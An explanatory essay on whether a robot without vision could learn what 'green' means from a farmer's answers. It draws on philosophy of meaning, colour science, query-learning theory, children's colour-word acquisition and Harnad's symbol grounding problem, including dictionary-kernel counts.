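# Can a machine learn what "green" means by asking questions, without ever seeing anything green?

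## What it is to know the meaning of "green"

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether a person or machine could learn what "green" means without seeing anything green. A robot with no camera could ask a farmer which vegetables are green and record the answers. Some think the robot could acquire the concept this way as well as a child does, while others think seeing gives knowledge of a quality that no text or conversation can supply. The question goes back at least to the seventeenth century, and it has become practical since engineers began to build language models, which are programs that learn to use words from enormous quantities of text.

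Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "know what 'green' means", which covers at least four different things:

- *Verbal competence* is using the word correctly in talk and inference. Someone who has it knows that lettuce is green, that green is a colour, and that green is closer to blue than to red.
- *Reference* is the relation between the word and the things or property in the world that it stands for.
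- *Recognition* is being able to pick out green things by sensing them, without being told which they are.
- *Knowledge of the look* is knowing what it is like to see green. Philosophers call felt qualities of this kind qualia.

### How the four come apart

Most sighted adults have all four, so the four are easy to confuse. A gardener with red-green colour blindness lacks at least one. Isherwood, Joyce and colleagues (2020), in *Plasticity in perception*, report that about 6% of men have an inherited deficiency of this type. Such a gardener knows that tomatoes start green and turn red, and he means by "green" what his customers mean. But he may fail to tell a ripe tomato on the vine from an unripe one of the same lightness. He may also not know what green looks like, since reports from the rare people who are colour-blind in only one eye suggest that the only hues they see with that eye are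 blues and yellows. Little of this shows in how he talks. Even people who lack one type of colour receptor use a wide range of colour words in much the same pattern as everyone else, perhaps because they rely on lightness and other cues or have learned how others talk. For this reason Isherwood and colleagues warn against inferring what people see from the colour names they use.

A speaker can refer to something with even less knowledge. Hilary Putnam wrote in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms and his word "beech" to beeches, because other people can tell the trees apart and he used the words as they do. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. Using a word with the meaning it has for those who know more is *deference*, and people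 can do this with colour words too. Many people could ask a shop for puce curtains without being able to pick them out.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* (2015), Putnam and others who hold such views still require a speaker to know something to refer to things with a word. On their view, a person who believes that manatees are a kind of household appliance does not refer to manatees by using the word "manatee".

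A person can also know how green looks without having the rest. An English visitor to Budapest knows how green looks but not what "zöld" means, though a one-word translation would fix that. A woman who goes blind at forty may remember for years how green looks but be unable to find the green pepper in a bowl.

In *On the Structure of Lexical Competence*, Diego Marconi (1995) drew a similar distinction between inferential competence, which rests on relations between words, and referential competence, which rests on relations between words and the world through perception. Despite its name, referential competence is closer to recognition than to reference, since it consists in naming things and applying words to them. A zoologist who works from books may know far more facts about manatees than someone who has lived among them, and yet be worse at spotting one. Marconi also cited neuropsychological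 evidence that some patients lose the ability to apply words to things while their grasp of the relations between words stays intact, and that others show the reverse. These cases are better evidence than any imagined case that the two abilities are separate. But the patients presumably had both abilities when they learned their words, so their cases leave open whether a learner could acquire one without ever having the other.

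### How colour vision works

Daylight is a mixture of many wavelengths. A lettuce leaf absorbs much of the light at the long and short ends of the visible range and reflects more of the middle. The reflected light enters the eye and falls on the cones, the receptor cells used for daytime colour vision. Most people have three types. The review *The mechanism of human color vision and potential implanted devices* (2024) gives their peak absorption as about 560 nanometres for the long-wavelength (L) type, 530 for the medium (M) type, and 425 for the short (S) type.

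Each type also responds, less strongly, to a broad band of other wavelengths. A cone's total response to a light is the amount of light at each wavelength multiplied by the cone's sensitivity there, added up over all wavelengths. A dim light near the cone's peak and a bright light far from it can produce the same total, so a single cone is colour-blind. Colour vision depends on comparing the totals from all three types.

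So the visual system reduces a whole spectrum to three numbers, and physically different lights can yield the same three. For example, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color*, pure light of 577 nanometres looks exactly the same yellow as an equal mixture of 540 and 670 nanometres. Lights that match in this way are called metamers.

The overlap between the cones also limits which colours people can see. Natural light that excites the M cones also excites at least one of the other types. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) aimed tiny doses of laser light at individual cells to excite M cones and as little else as possible. Their participants saw a blue-green more saturated than any natural one.

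Nerve cells in the retina begin comparing the cone signals. Some respond to the difference between the L and M signals, some to the difference between S and the other two combined, and some add L and M together, which gives a measure of brightness. Vision scientists call the subtraction *opponent processing*. The colour-blind gardener has little or no L–M difference, and so loses the contrast between reddish and greenish. The nineteenth-century physiologist Ewald Hering arrived at the idea of opposed colours from the way colours look, before these cells were discovered. Things can look bluish green or yellowish green but not, under ordinary conditions, reddish green, so he proposed that red opposes green, blue opposes yellow, and black opposes white. The cone differences are not the same as Hering's pairs. According to *Sensations from a single M-cone depend on the activity of surrounding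 S-cones*, the main opponent channels in the relay station between eye and cortex do not map directly onto the pairs that experimenters measure in people's judgments, and how the brain gets from one to the other is still in dispute.

Colours also resemble one another to different degrees. A *colour space* maps these resemblances, using distance to represent how different two colours look. In the Munsell system, ten principal hues form a circle, with green two steps from blue and four from red. Another widely used space, CIELab, gives every colour three coordinates: lightness (L\*), a position between green and red (a\*), and a position between blue and yellow (b\*). The difference between two colours is the straight-line distance between them, √((ΔL\*)² + (Δa\*)² + (Δb\*)²). *From pictures to reality* counts both systems among the spaces that best model how people experience colour.

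Nobody could derive this map from the physics of light. Wavelengths lie along a line from red to violet, whereas hues form a circle, joined by purples that no single wavelength produces. Even a red with no hint of purple or orange is missing from the rainbow (*Cone opponent functional domains in primary visual cortex combine signals*, 2022). But a speaker can describe much of the map in words, for example by saying that turquoise lies between green and blue, and lime between green and yellow. Would someone who knew the entire map thereby know what green looks like? A famous thought experiment about a colour scientist who has never seen colour raises a similar question.

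### Why "green" is a hard test

Some words can be learned from a definition alone. A child can learn "bachelor" by being told it means "unmarried man", and anyone who understands "three", "straight" and "side" can work out what a triangle is before seeing one. "Green" doesn't seem to be learnable in this way.

The classic explanation comes from John Locke's late seventeenth-century work *An essay concerning human understanding*. Locke said that a definition shows the meaning of one word by means of several others, each of which contributes a different idea. A colour word cannot be defined this way because the idea it stands for has no parts. Locke called such ideas simple and held that they enter the mind only through the appropriate sense. He invited doubters to try conveying the taste of pineapple in words. Comparisons with familiar flavours would bring the listener nearer, but the result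 would still be very different from the taste itself. By contrast, a person who knows all the colours but has never seen a rainbow can learn exactly what one is from a description of its shape, its size and the order of its bands.

Locke also noticed that if every word needed a definition in other words, defining would never end. A modern form of this worry is the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols can mean anything to the system that uses them if each one is explained only by other symbols.

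Two centuries later the philosopher G. E. Moore made the same point about yellow in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* (1903). He argued that one can define a horse by listing its properties, but nobody can explain yellow to a person who does not already know it. Vision science makes a similar distinction among colours. Orange is a yellowish red, so a description could give someone who knew yellow and red some idea of orange. But *Cone Photoreceptor Sensitivities and Unique Hue Chromatic Responses* treats green, along with red, yellow and blue, as a *unique hue*, one that contains no trace of any other.

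Physics does not supply the missing definition. Because of metamers, no single wavelength or mixture of wavelengths is common to everything that looks yellow, and the surfaces of yellow things differ too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as a long and possibly endless list of physical conditions united only by looking yellow to people. The same problem applies to green. The definition "a thing is green if it looks green to normal observers in normal conditions" may well be true, but it doesn't help a learner who does not know how green looks. A geometer, by contrast, can define "square" without mentioning appearances. "The colour of grass" is more helpful because it tells the listener which colour the speaker means. That may be enough for reference and for a fair amount of conversation, but the listener would still need to look at some grass to use the description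 to find a green jumper.

Locke concluded that a person who has never had the idea a word stands for can never know what the word means. This follows only if the meaning of a word is an idea in the speaker's mind, which Locke assumed. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept everything he wrote about pineapples and still think it possible to learn the meaning of "green" from words.

### Three accounts of what gives a word its meaning

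According to *conceptual role semantics*, a family of theories, a word's meaning lies in its role among other words and thoughts. On a simple version, understanding "brother" means being ready to infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and "x has parents" from "x is a brother". Defenders often point out that a thermostat responds reliably to its surroundings but understands nothing. Similarly, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* explains that responding differently to red things is not enough for having the concept red; one must also know that red things are coloured and are not blue. Theorists in this family disagree about how far a role extends. "Short-armed" versions count only the links between words, which a learner could in principle master through conversation. "Long-armed" versions add the links from perception to words and from words to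 action, such as saying "green" on seeing a lettuce, or reaching for the lettuce on hearing "green". Critics object that no two people draw exactly the same inferences, so no two people would ever mean the same thing by a word. Some defenders answer that similar meanings are enough.

Another family of theories explains meaning by causal and social links outside the speaker's head. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like this one except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O but another compound, XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts and feelings, but "water" referred to H₂O when one of them used it and to XYZ when the other did, because each community had a different liquid around it. Saul Kripke similarly argued that a name refers to its bearer through a chain of speakers, each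 of whom picked it up from someone earlier. Tyler Burge appealed to the community's standards: a patient who believes that arthritis can spread to the muscles still means arthritis by the word, but is mistaken about the disease. For colour words, the social link looks more promising than the chemical one, since green things, unlike samples of water, do not seem to share a hidden nature. On either account, a speaker with the right connections could refer to green without being able to recognise it or knowing what it looks like.

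Other theories hold that experience gives a word its meaning. Locke's, the purest case, identifies meanings with private ideas, but a modern version need not. Xie and Alanwar (2026) describe two such positions in their review of the current dispute about language models, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*. Bisk and colleagues hold that shared experience of the world makes utterances meaningful. Lake and Murphy argue that models built on word statistics come close to people's judgments of which words are similar, but miss the perceptual content, goals and beliefs that words carry. The usual worry about these theories is that experience is private but language is public. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a community in which everyone has a box that nobody else can look into and calls whatever is in it a "beetle". People can use the word in conversation whatever the boxes contain.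 If lettuce looked different to two people who agreed about the colour of every vegetable, a theory that identified the meaning of "green" with how green things look would imply that they meant different things by the word.

These accounts can be combined. In the 1980s Brian Loar, Colin McGinn and Ned Block, among others, proposed that meaning has two independent aspects, one of which is conceptual role while the other depends on the outside world. On their view, the two speakers of 1750 shared one aspect of "water" and differed in the other. Someone who had talked about colours but never seen them might likewise share with everyone else both the reference of "green" and much of its conceptual role. That would leave the two sides to argue over whether the look of green is part of what the word means or something else that sighted speakers know about the colour.

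## A robot asks a farmer about lettuces and carrots

Suppose the robot with no camera works on the farmer's land. It has hands, a microphone and a voice, but nothing that senses light. It can hold a conversation in English and knows the names of the vegetables, but it has never learned the word "green". It asks the farmer whether a lettuce is green, then asks the same about a carrot and a pea. The farmer says that the lettuce and the pea are green and the carrot is not. The robot stores each answer, infers what it can, and keeps asking for as long as the farmer is willing to answer.

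After some months, a visitor quizzes the robot alongside a four-year-old who grew up on the farm. Both say that cucumbers are green, that beetroots are not, and that tomatoes start out green. The robot also does well on things it never asked about. For example, when the visitor mentions that rocket is a leafy salad plant, the robot guesses that rocket is green.

The child also learned the word from adults, who said "yes, that's green" and "no, that one's red". If the robot and the child give the same answers after similar teaching, it seems arbitrary to credit only the child with the concept. Whether this argument works depends on how much a learner can learn from yes-or-no answers, and on how children learn colour words.

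### What the answers can teach

Computer scientists call a question like "Is a lettuce green?" a *membership query*. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) analyzes learning from such questions mathematically. The concept is an unknown set of items, and the learner starts with a hypothesis space, the collection of sets that the concept might be. The learner names an item, and the teacher says whether it belongs to the unknown set. To succeed, the learner must eventually stop asking and name exactly the right set in a single guess.

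Each answer carries one bit of information, so the number of questions the robot needs depends on how many possibilities it has to tell apart. Suppose it describes vegetables by five yes-or-no attributes that it can check without eyes: leafy, crunchy, round, bigger than a fist, and strong-smelling. It can then describe 2⁵ = 32 kinds of vegetable.

Now suppose the farmer uses the phrase "salad leaf" for anything that is leafy and not strong-smelling. A concept of this form, which requires certain attributes and ignores the rest, is a *conjunction*. The robot knows that the concept is a conjunction but doesn't know which attributes matter. The farmer gives it one example, a lettuce that is leafy, crunchy, round, big and mild. The robot then changes one attribute at a time and asks about the result:

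| A vegetable like the lettuce, but... | Farmer's answer | What the robot concludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| not leafy | no | It must be leafy |
| soft | yes | Crunchiness doesn't matter |
| long | yes | Roundness doesn't matter |
| small | yes | Size doesn't matter |
| strong-smelling | no | It must be mild |

After five questions the robot can classify all 32 kinds correctly, although it has heard about only six of them. No method could guarantee success with fewer questions. Once the robot has the lettuce, each attribute either must match the lettuce or doesn't matter, which leaves 32 possible concepts. Five yes-or-no answers can tell apart at most 32.

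Having the lettuce as an example saves the robot many questions. Without an example, it might be looking for a concept that fits only one kind of vegetable, and each "no" would eliminate only the kind it had just asked about. Angluin proved that a learner without an example may need 2ⁿ − 1 questions for n attributes, which is 31 here.

If the farmer's word could stand for any set of the 32 kinds, there are 2³² possible concepts, more than four billion, and the robot has to ask about every kind. Even after 31 answers it can't predict the last one, because two concepts still fit all the answers, one that includes the last kind and one that leaves it out. The robot that learned "salad leaf" could predict answers only because it assumed, correctly, that the concept had a simple form.

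"Green" has no such form in terms of these attributes. A green cabbage and a red cabbage can be alike in all five, yet the farmer says yes only to the green one. So "green" doesn't match any set of the 32 kinds, however complicated. More attributes would help only if they were connected with colour, and even then the farmer could paint a carrot green without changing its shape, size or crunch.

The robot ends up with a list (lettuces yes, carrots no, red cabbages no) and some proxies for green. Leafy things are usually green, and hard tomatoes are more likely to be green than soft ones. Angluin also discusses a more lenient standard from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, on which a learner only has to be *probably approximately correct*. The learner receives labelled items drawn at random from some source, and it succeeds if, with high probability, its guess is wrong about only a small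 fraction of the items from that source. "Leafy" might meet this standard on a farm where nearly everything leafy is green and nearly everything else isn't, but it would be useless in a toy shop.

The robot also has trouble posing some of the questions it needs. Angluin noticed this problem for a system learning to recognise tumours, which might have to produce realistic X-rays to ask an expert about them. The robot can hold up a cabbage and ask about it. It can also ask whether turquoise is green, because turquoise has a name. But it cannot mix a series of shades between green and blue to find out where the farmer stops calling them green.

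### What asking adds to reading

If the robot never asked anything and only overheard the farmer naming green things, it could guess that everything is green, and nothing it heard would contradict that. Examples of green things can show the robot that its guess is too narrow, but it has to hear that something isn't green to learn that its guess is too broad.

E. M. Gold proved in 1967 that a difference of this kind can determine whether learning is possible at all. *Robots That Learn* (Suppes and Crangle, 1990) states two of his theorems about regular and context-free grammars, which are two classes of formal grammar. A learner that receives only grammatical sentences cannot, in general, identify which grammar in the class produced them, even if the supply of sentences never ends. It can if it is also able to ask an informant whether a given expression is grammatical.

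To see why, suppose the language could be either any finite collection of sentences or one infinite language that contains all such collections. After a hundred sentences, the learner can't tell whether it has heard the whole language or just the beginning. If it always guesses that it has heard everything, it will never identify the infinite language. If it ever guesses the infinite language when the language is finite, no later sentence will show that it was wrong. An informant who can say "no, that isn't a sentence" removes the difficulty.

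These theorems are about grammar and apply only loosely to word meaning. Gold's learner never hears that anything is ungrammatical, but a robot that reads about vegetables will find plenty of evidence about what isn't green, since people write that carrots are orange. So reading probably teaches more about "green" than the theorems suggest. Asking lets the robot choose the question, so if no book mentions the colour of a celeriac, it can ask the farmer. Suppes and Crangle say that the theorems don't help anyone design a robot but can show that some approaches are hopeless.

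Suppes and Crangle also worked out how a robot could learn from spoken corrections where to stop in front of a pair of doors. The robot represents the right place as a probability distribution over positions from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right, with every position equally likely at the start. In a sample session it stops at 0.025 and is told "Right a little!" It moves by half the standard deviation, to 0.169. After "A little more!" it moves to 0.211. Each of these corrections centres the distribution on the new position and narrows it, so later moves get smaller. The operator then tells the robot not to be so careful, which widens the distribution again. On its next attempt it stops at 0.173, moves to 0.247 after "Right again!", and is told "That's fine!"

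This robot could already tell one position from another and move between them, so the operator could guide it to the target with words, without ever giving it the coordinates. The farm robot has no comparable ability with colour. It could store a description of a scale from green to red, but it couldn't tell where on that scale the cabbage in its hand belonged. If someone told it "a bit greener than that one", it could remember the comparison but couldn't use it to find a greener cabbage.

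### Why answers never settle how to go on

The worked example depended on an assumption about the form of the concept. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented word, "grue", to show how strong that dependence is. In one version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then.

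Every green lettuce the farmer has looked at is also grue. So all the farmer's answers fit the hypothesis that "green" means grue as well as they fit the ordinary one. The two hypotheses differ only for things that nobody examines until 2100.

Goodman argued that whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words one starts with. For an English speaker, the definition of "grue" has to mention a date. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and "bleen" (blue if examined before 2100 and otherwise green) would instead need a date to define "green". For them, a thing is green if it is grue and examined before 2100, or bleen and not examined before then.

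The robot could ask, "If nobody looks at a lettuce until 2101, can it still be a green one, like the lettuces here?" A sensible farmer would say yes, which would rule out this version of grue. But other versions switch on a different date, in a particular field, or above a certain weight, and the robot can't ask about them all. The robot had the same problem when the concept could be any set of the 32 kinds, except that now the number of kinds has no limit.

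Goodman's puzzle applies equally to the child, who has also seen only lettuces that someone has examined. The child never seriously considers grue, presumably because green things look alike to it whatever the date, and it expects a word to refer to things that look alike. The robot's designers could build in a preference too, for instance against concepts that depend on dates. So grue gives no reason to think that the robot in particular must fail. It does mean that neither learner gets the concept from the farmer's answers alone, because each also needs some sense of which things go together. For colours, the child gets that sense from its eyes.

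### How children learn colour words

Children can sort colours long before they can talk. *Origins of Mind*, a set of university lecture notes, surveys the evidence. At about four months, infants respond differently to a change from one colour category to another than to an equally large change within a category. By nine months they can use colour to tell whether an object is one they saw earlier. Two-year-olds who don't understand any colour words can learn the names of toy dinosaurs that differ only in colour.

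Children learn colour words much later. Reports from around 1900 put mastery as late as age eight, and recent ones put it at three or four. Until then, children say the words but cannot apply them reliably. *The Enigma of Number*, a study of how children learn number words, likens sighted children's early use of colour words to that of blind children, who can say "yellow banana" but cannot pick out unfamiliar objects by colour. *Introducing Mr. Three* (2024) reports on children partway through learning colour words, selected because they chose the wrong fish when asked for the purple one. Of these children, 38% chose correctly for "green", 24% for "pink" and 9% for "gray".

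A child learning "green" has to work out at least that it is a word for a colour and which colours it covers. An experiment from the 1970s suggests that children can learn the first of these quickly. Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett introduced young children to "chromium" as a name for an olive colour, by asking for "not the red tray, the chromium one". Carey (2011) recalls in *Beyond Fast Mapping* that over half of the children still showed some knowledge of the word six to ten weeks later, after hearing it only a few times. All of those children had learned that it was a colour word, but many had not learned which colour and used it for green or brown things.

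The robot could infer from the contrast with "red" that "chromium" was probably a colour word too. But the child could see a tray, so could also make a first guess about the colour.

Wagner, Dobkins and Barner (2012), in *Color word learning is a gradual inductive process*, studied how children get from that first guess to adult use. They suspected that the hard part was finding the boundaries between colour words. Many psychologists had thought that children were slow to realise that colour words are about colour, and learned the rest quickly once they did. Wagner and colleagues showed children eleven colours twice, once on cardboard fish and once under the flaps of a book, and asked each time, "What color is it?" They analysed the answers of 98 children aged from 22 months to just over five years, with an average age of three.

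When a child used a colour word for the wrong colour, 76% of the time the child also used that word for the right colour on both occasions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. A typical child called both orange and red things "red". Of the mistakes, 52% involved neighbouring colours, compared with 27% expected by chance.

Eight of the children, aged two years and five months on average, did not use any colour word exactly as adults do. Yet 72% of the words they misapplied were words they also used for the right colour both times, compared with 23% expected by chance. The group was small, and its tendency to confuse neighbouring colours was weaker (26% against 18%), but the result suggests that children have roughly the right idea about a colour word from around the time they start using it.

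Children's colour categories seem to be too broad at first, and to shrink as they learn competing words such as "orange". But these children might have known that orange wasn't red, and said "red" only because they had no better word. To check, Wagner and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the adult chose the word and the child had to hand over the matching fish. If children's categories were already accurate, a child who knew "red" should have handed over the red fish. The researchers analysed 20 children aged from 23 to 48 months, who made mistakes on 79 of 216 trials. Of these mistakes, 58% involved neighbouring colours, compared with 30% expected by chance. The same researchers' journal article of the following year, *Slow mapping* (2013), names the process in its title.

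The process takes time partly because eyesight does not determine where the boundaries between colours lie, so even a child who sees perfectly well has to learn from other people where "green" ends. Languages have between two and about twelve basic colour words and divide the colours differently. Wagner and colleagues mention that Culina, spoken in Peru, and Chácobo, spoken in Bolivia, each have four basic colour words, but only Culina marks a boundary between red and yellow.

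### Whether the robot does as well as a child

These findings help the robot's defender more than one might expect. A child can't learn whether English speakers call a turquoise jug green just by looking at it, and has to rely on other people, as the robot does. A two-year-old who says "yellow banana" but can't pick out a yellow block has about the same command of "yellow" as a robot with a list. The robot may even do better in conversation, because it won't call an orange "red".

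The defender can also argue that the child has no more direct access to greenness than the robot does. Light from a lettuce causes signals in the child's eye, those signals cause others in the brain, and the adult's "yes, green" arrives as one more signal through the ear. Inputs cause internal states in the robot too. If signals are all the child has, it is hard to see why a machine should need more. Suppes and Crangle are similarly sceptical of claims that machines and living things differ in principle in what they can learn. They point out that the stupidity of existing robots does not prove that better ones are impossible.

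This is a good argument against the view that no machine could learn "green". It is much weaker support for the idea that a robot without a camera could, because learning the word depends on which differences in the world change the learner's internal states. If someone replaces a green lettuce with a red one of the same size, weight and texture, the child's internal states change but the robot's stay the same.

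The farmer can test the robot by going home and leaving it a box of twenty plastic blocks, ten green and ten red, that feel, weigh and smell the same. A child who has learned the words "green" and "red" can sort the blocks by sight. The robot can only guess, and on average it will get ten right. Another thousand questions about vegetables would not raise its score, because it cannot sense any difference between the blocks. If the farmer comes back, the robot can get all twenty right by asking about each block, but then it is only recording what the farmer sees.

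The defender might reply that the farmer serves as the robot's eye. A child relies on its retina, and we still say the child learns what "green" means. On this view, a part can count as the learner's even if it is outside the learner's body.

A robot could see through a camera on a pole across the yard, so it shouldn't matter that the farmer is separate from the robot. What matters is the kind of information the farmer supplies. A child's retina passes on information about light, and the child takes years to learn which patterns in it people call "green". The farmer tells the robot only whether something is green, so the robot never learns to recognise those patterns. If the farmer mistakenly called a yellow courgette green, a four-year-old could object, but the robot could at most notice that the answer conflicted with others it had heard.

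Suppose instead that the farmer pointed an instrument at each block and read out how much light the block reflected at different wavelengths. The robot could learn to classify those readings itself and then sort blocks the farmer had never named, which would make it much more like the child. But it would be sensing light, though slowly and through the farmer's reports, so it would have more in common with robots that ask questions and also have cameras.

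The robot plausibly learns "green" as well as a two-year-old does, but it doesn't learn it as well as a four-year-old. It has learned a good deal about how to use the word, and it may manage to refer to green by deferring to the farmer, but it has not learned to recognise green. Sorting the box of blocks doesn't test whether a machine knows what green looks like, because a machine with a cheap colour sensor could do it, and few people would conclude that this machine knew what it was like to see green.

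People who argue about such cases often have different items from this list in mind. In an April 2023 debate on the Extropy mailing list about whether the language model GPT-4 understood words, Brent Allsop wrote that text alone can never tell anyone what redness is like, and that a person needs pictures for that. Santostasi (2023), in *GPT-4 on its inability to solve the symbol grounding problem*, replied that a description isn't supposed to reproduce the experience. He compared it to a map, which is useful even though nobody gets wet by touching the blue line that stands for a river. He didn't dispute that a map-reader misses the experience of the landscape. So they disagreed less about what words can convey than about whether the part they leave out matters. Two years later, LaForge (2025), in *Quantitative Qualia and the Science of Redness*, described a way for AI to learn to use colours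 without a programmed definition of red. In the thread that followed, Allsop granted that an intelligence with only words could discover and model colour qualities.

In another message, Santostasi told a different opponent, Gordon Swobe, that words don't need things to refer to, because relationships between things are enough for meaning. As evidence he offered computer code in which GPT-4 had drawn an apple and a pear. The apple's body was a circle with a radius of 40 units, and the pear's was a curve that narrowed towards the top. This is a fair example for shape, since words alone can define a circle or a triangle. But the code gave the colours only as the words "red" and "lightgreen". GPT-4 relied on the web browser to look up what light to put on the screen, much as the robot relies on the farmer to look at the lettuce.

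## A learner with only a dictionary

If relationships are enough for meaning, as Santostasi claimed, a dictionary should be enough to learn a language from, since it relates every word to other words. The psychologist Stevan Harnad argued in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) that it isn't. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of characters, finds more characters, looks those up too, and keeps going without ever discovering what any of them means.

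Harnad thought that learning Chinese from a dictionary alone would be difficult but possible for someone who already speaks another language. Codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts with similarly little information, but they could draw on a first language and some knowledge of the world, including what people in an ancient culture were likely to write about. Someone learning Chinese from the dictionary as a first language would have neither, and Harnad thought this impossible. He added in a footnote that having all of Chinese literature wouldn't help.

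The argument grew out of John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined carrying out by hand a program that answers written questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker would. He would compare the shapes of symbols, follow the rules and hand back more symbols, without understanding any of them. A computer running the program would do only what he does, so he concluded that it wouldn't understand Chinese either. Many critics reply that the whole system of man, rules and paper would understand Chinese, even if the man didn't. Harnad accepted Searle's conclusion. The symbols in the room have meanings only for the people outside who read them, so he asked how a system's symbols could mean something to the system itself.

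### Harnad's solution

Defenders of symbolic theories of mind usually answered that one has to connect the symbols to the world in the right way. Harnad thought this skipped the hard part, which is explaining how a system picks out the things its symbols refer to. His proposal builds up from the senses in three stages.

Light from a horse forms a pattern on the retina. An *iconic representation* is an internal copy that preserves the pattern's shape. A learner can judge how alike two animals look by laying one copy over another and measuring the mismatch, even if it doesn't know what either animal is.

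Copies aren't enough for recognising a horse, because horses cast endless shapes, which blend into those of mules and donkeys. The learner also needs a *categorical representation*, a detector that keeps only the features that separate horses from things they might be confused with. People may be born with some detectors but have to learn most of them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these detectors by adjusting its connections whenever it misnamed something.

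A name attached to a detector is only a label. It becomes a symbol, in Harnad's sense, when the learner can combine it with other names into statements about which things belong to which categories. His example is "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes". Someone who can recognise horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra could use this description to identify one. "Zebra" gets its grounding from the other two words. This is *indirect grounding*, whereas a word learned by sensing what it names has *direct grounding*. Harnad insisted that some words must be grounded directly, but not that "horse" and "stripes" are among them.

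For "green", the copy would presumably preserve something like the pattern of cone signals, and the detector would respond to the patterns produced by things English speakers call green. "Turquoise" could then be grounded through "green" and "blue", but no pair of words could ground "green" in the same way.

### Which of the robot's words need grounding

Harnad's later paper *Symbol Grounding and the Origin of Language* (2002) calls the two routes *sensorimotor toil* and *symbolic theft*. Toil is learning a category by trial and error, as when someone samples mushrooms and finds out which ones make them ill. Theft is learning it from someone who already knows it and says, for example, that a toadstool is a white mushroom with red spots. Harnad conceded that "gift" might be a better word, since the person who shares the category loses nothing. He used "Darwinian theft" for detectors that an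 animal inherits, such as a frog's for bugs. Symbolic theft saves time and sometimes lives, but the learner must already have grounded "mushroom", "white", "red" and "spots", so Harnad argued that not every category can be acquired by theft.

The farmer's robot could learn a good deal from descriptions. If the farmer says that a celeriac is a big, knobbly root that smells of celery, the robot can find one in a crate, provided it has handled roots and smelled celery. The toadstool description would help it less. It could learn "mushroom" by touch and smell, and perhaps "spots" if they were raised, but not "white" or "red".

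When the robot asks whether a lettuce is green, it needs to have already grounded the word "lettuce". If it can recognise a lettuce by touch, the farmer's "yes" lets it fetch something green on request. But if "lettuce", "pea" and "carrot" are only strings to it, the answers just add entries to its Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The robot also needs to have grounded "leafy" and "hard", which it uses to guess the colour of vegetables it hasn't asked about. "Is" and "not" don't need this kind of grounding, because they don't name anything.

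By Harnad's standard, all this gives the robot only a rough, local substitute for the concept "green". He counts a symbol as grounded if the robot can pick out the category it refers to, and he allows that everyone's categories are approximate and depend on the examples they have met. The robot's list of green vegetables lets it pick out green things fairly well on the farm but doesn't help with the box of blocks.

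A phrase can be meaningful to someone who will never see what it describes, so never seeing anything green does not by itself explain why the robot fails. Harnad's example is the "Peekaboo Unicorn", a horse with one horn that vanishes whenever anyone points an eye or an instrument at it. Nobody could see one, even in principle, yet the phrase is meaningful to anyone who has grounded "horse", "horn", "vanish" and the other words in its description. "Green" is harder to learn from words alone because it has no such parts to learn first, as Locke said of simple ideas.

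### How many words have to come first

Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, worked out how many words in four English dictionaries would have to be grounded directly (*The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, 2014). They treated each dictionary as a network with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define. A reader can learn a new word from its definition once they know every word in the definition. They looked for the smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the others in this way.

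A six-word dictionary shows how learning from a dictionary alone works. The count includes only nouns and adjectives, because function words such as "with" and "something" don't name categories.

| Word | Definition | Words the reader needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| plant | something with leaves | leaf |
| leaf | something on a plant | plant |
| green | like grass | grass |
| grass | a green plant | green, plant |
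| lettuce | a plant with green leaves | plant, green, leaf |
| salad | something with lettuce in it | lettuce |

A reader who knows none of these words can't start anywhere. "Plant" and "leaf" form a circle, and so do "green" and "grass". The reader must already know at least one word in each circle, so they need at least two. Two are enough, because someone who knows "plant" and "green" can learn "leaf" and "grass", then "lettuce", and finally "salad". There are four smallest sets, because either word from each circle will do.

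The same rule holds for any dictionary. A reader can learn every word in it if and only if the words they already know include at least one from every circle of definitions. They can't learn any of the words in a circle where they know none. Once they know a word in every circle, they can always find an unknown word whose definition uses only words they have learned, until none remain.

Real dictionaries have vast numbers of overlapping circles, and no known method finds the smallest set quickly in every case. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues began by repeatedly deleting words that no remaining definition used. In the toy dictionary, this removes "salad" and then "lettuce". What remains is the *kernel*, about a tenth of a real dictionary. They then searched the kernel for the smallest set:

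| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest set found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |

The figures for the two larger dictionaries may be slightly above the minimum. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for learners of English, and their editors meant to define everything with about 2,000 common words. They didn't always keep to this, but in principle they could have used less than a quarter as many.

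Each dictionary has a huge number of smallest sets, so no particular few hundred words are indispensable. Every set the researchers found includes words from two parts of the kernel. The *core* is a large group of words that all lead to one another through definitions and depend on nothing outside the group. (In the toy dictionary it is just "plant" and "leaf".) The *satellites* are small clusters around the core that also contain circles but depend on other words too, as "green" and "grass" depend on "plant". Core words are the most common and the earliest learned. Satellite words are somewhat rarer, more concrete and more often nouns. The core supplied 84% of the smallest set in the Cambridge dictionary and about half in WordNet.

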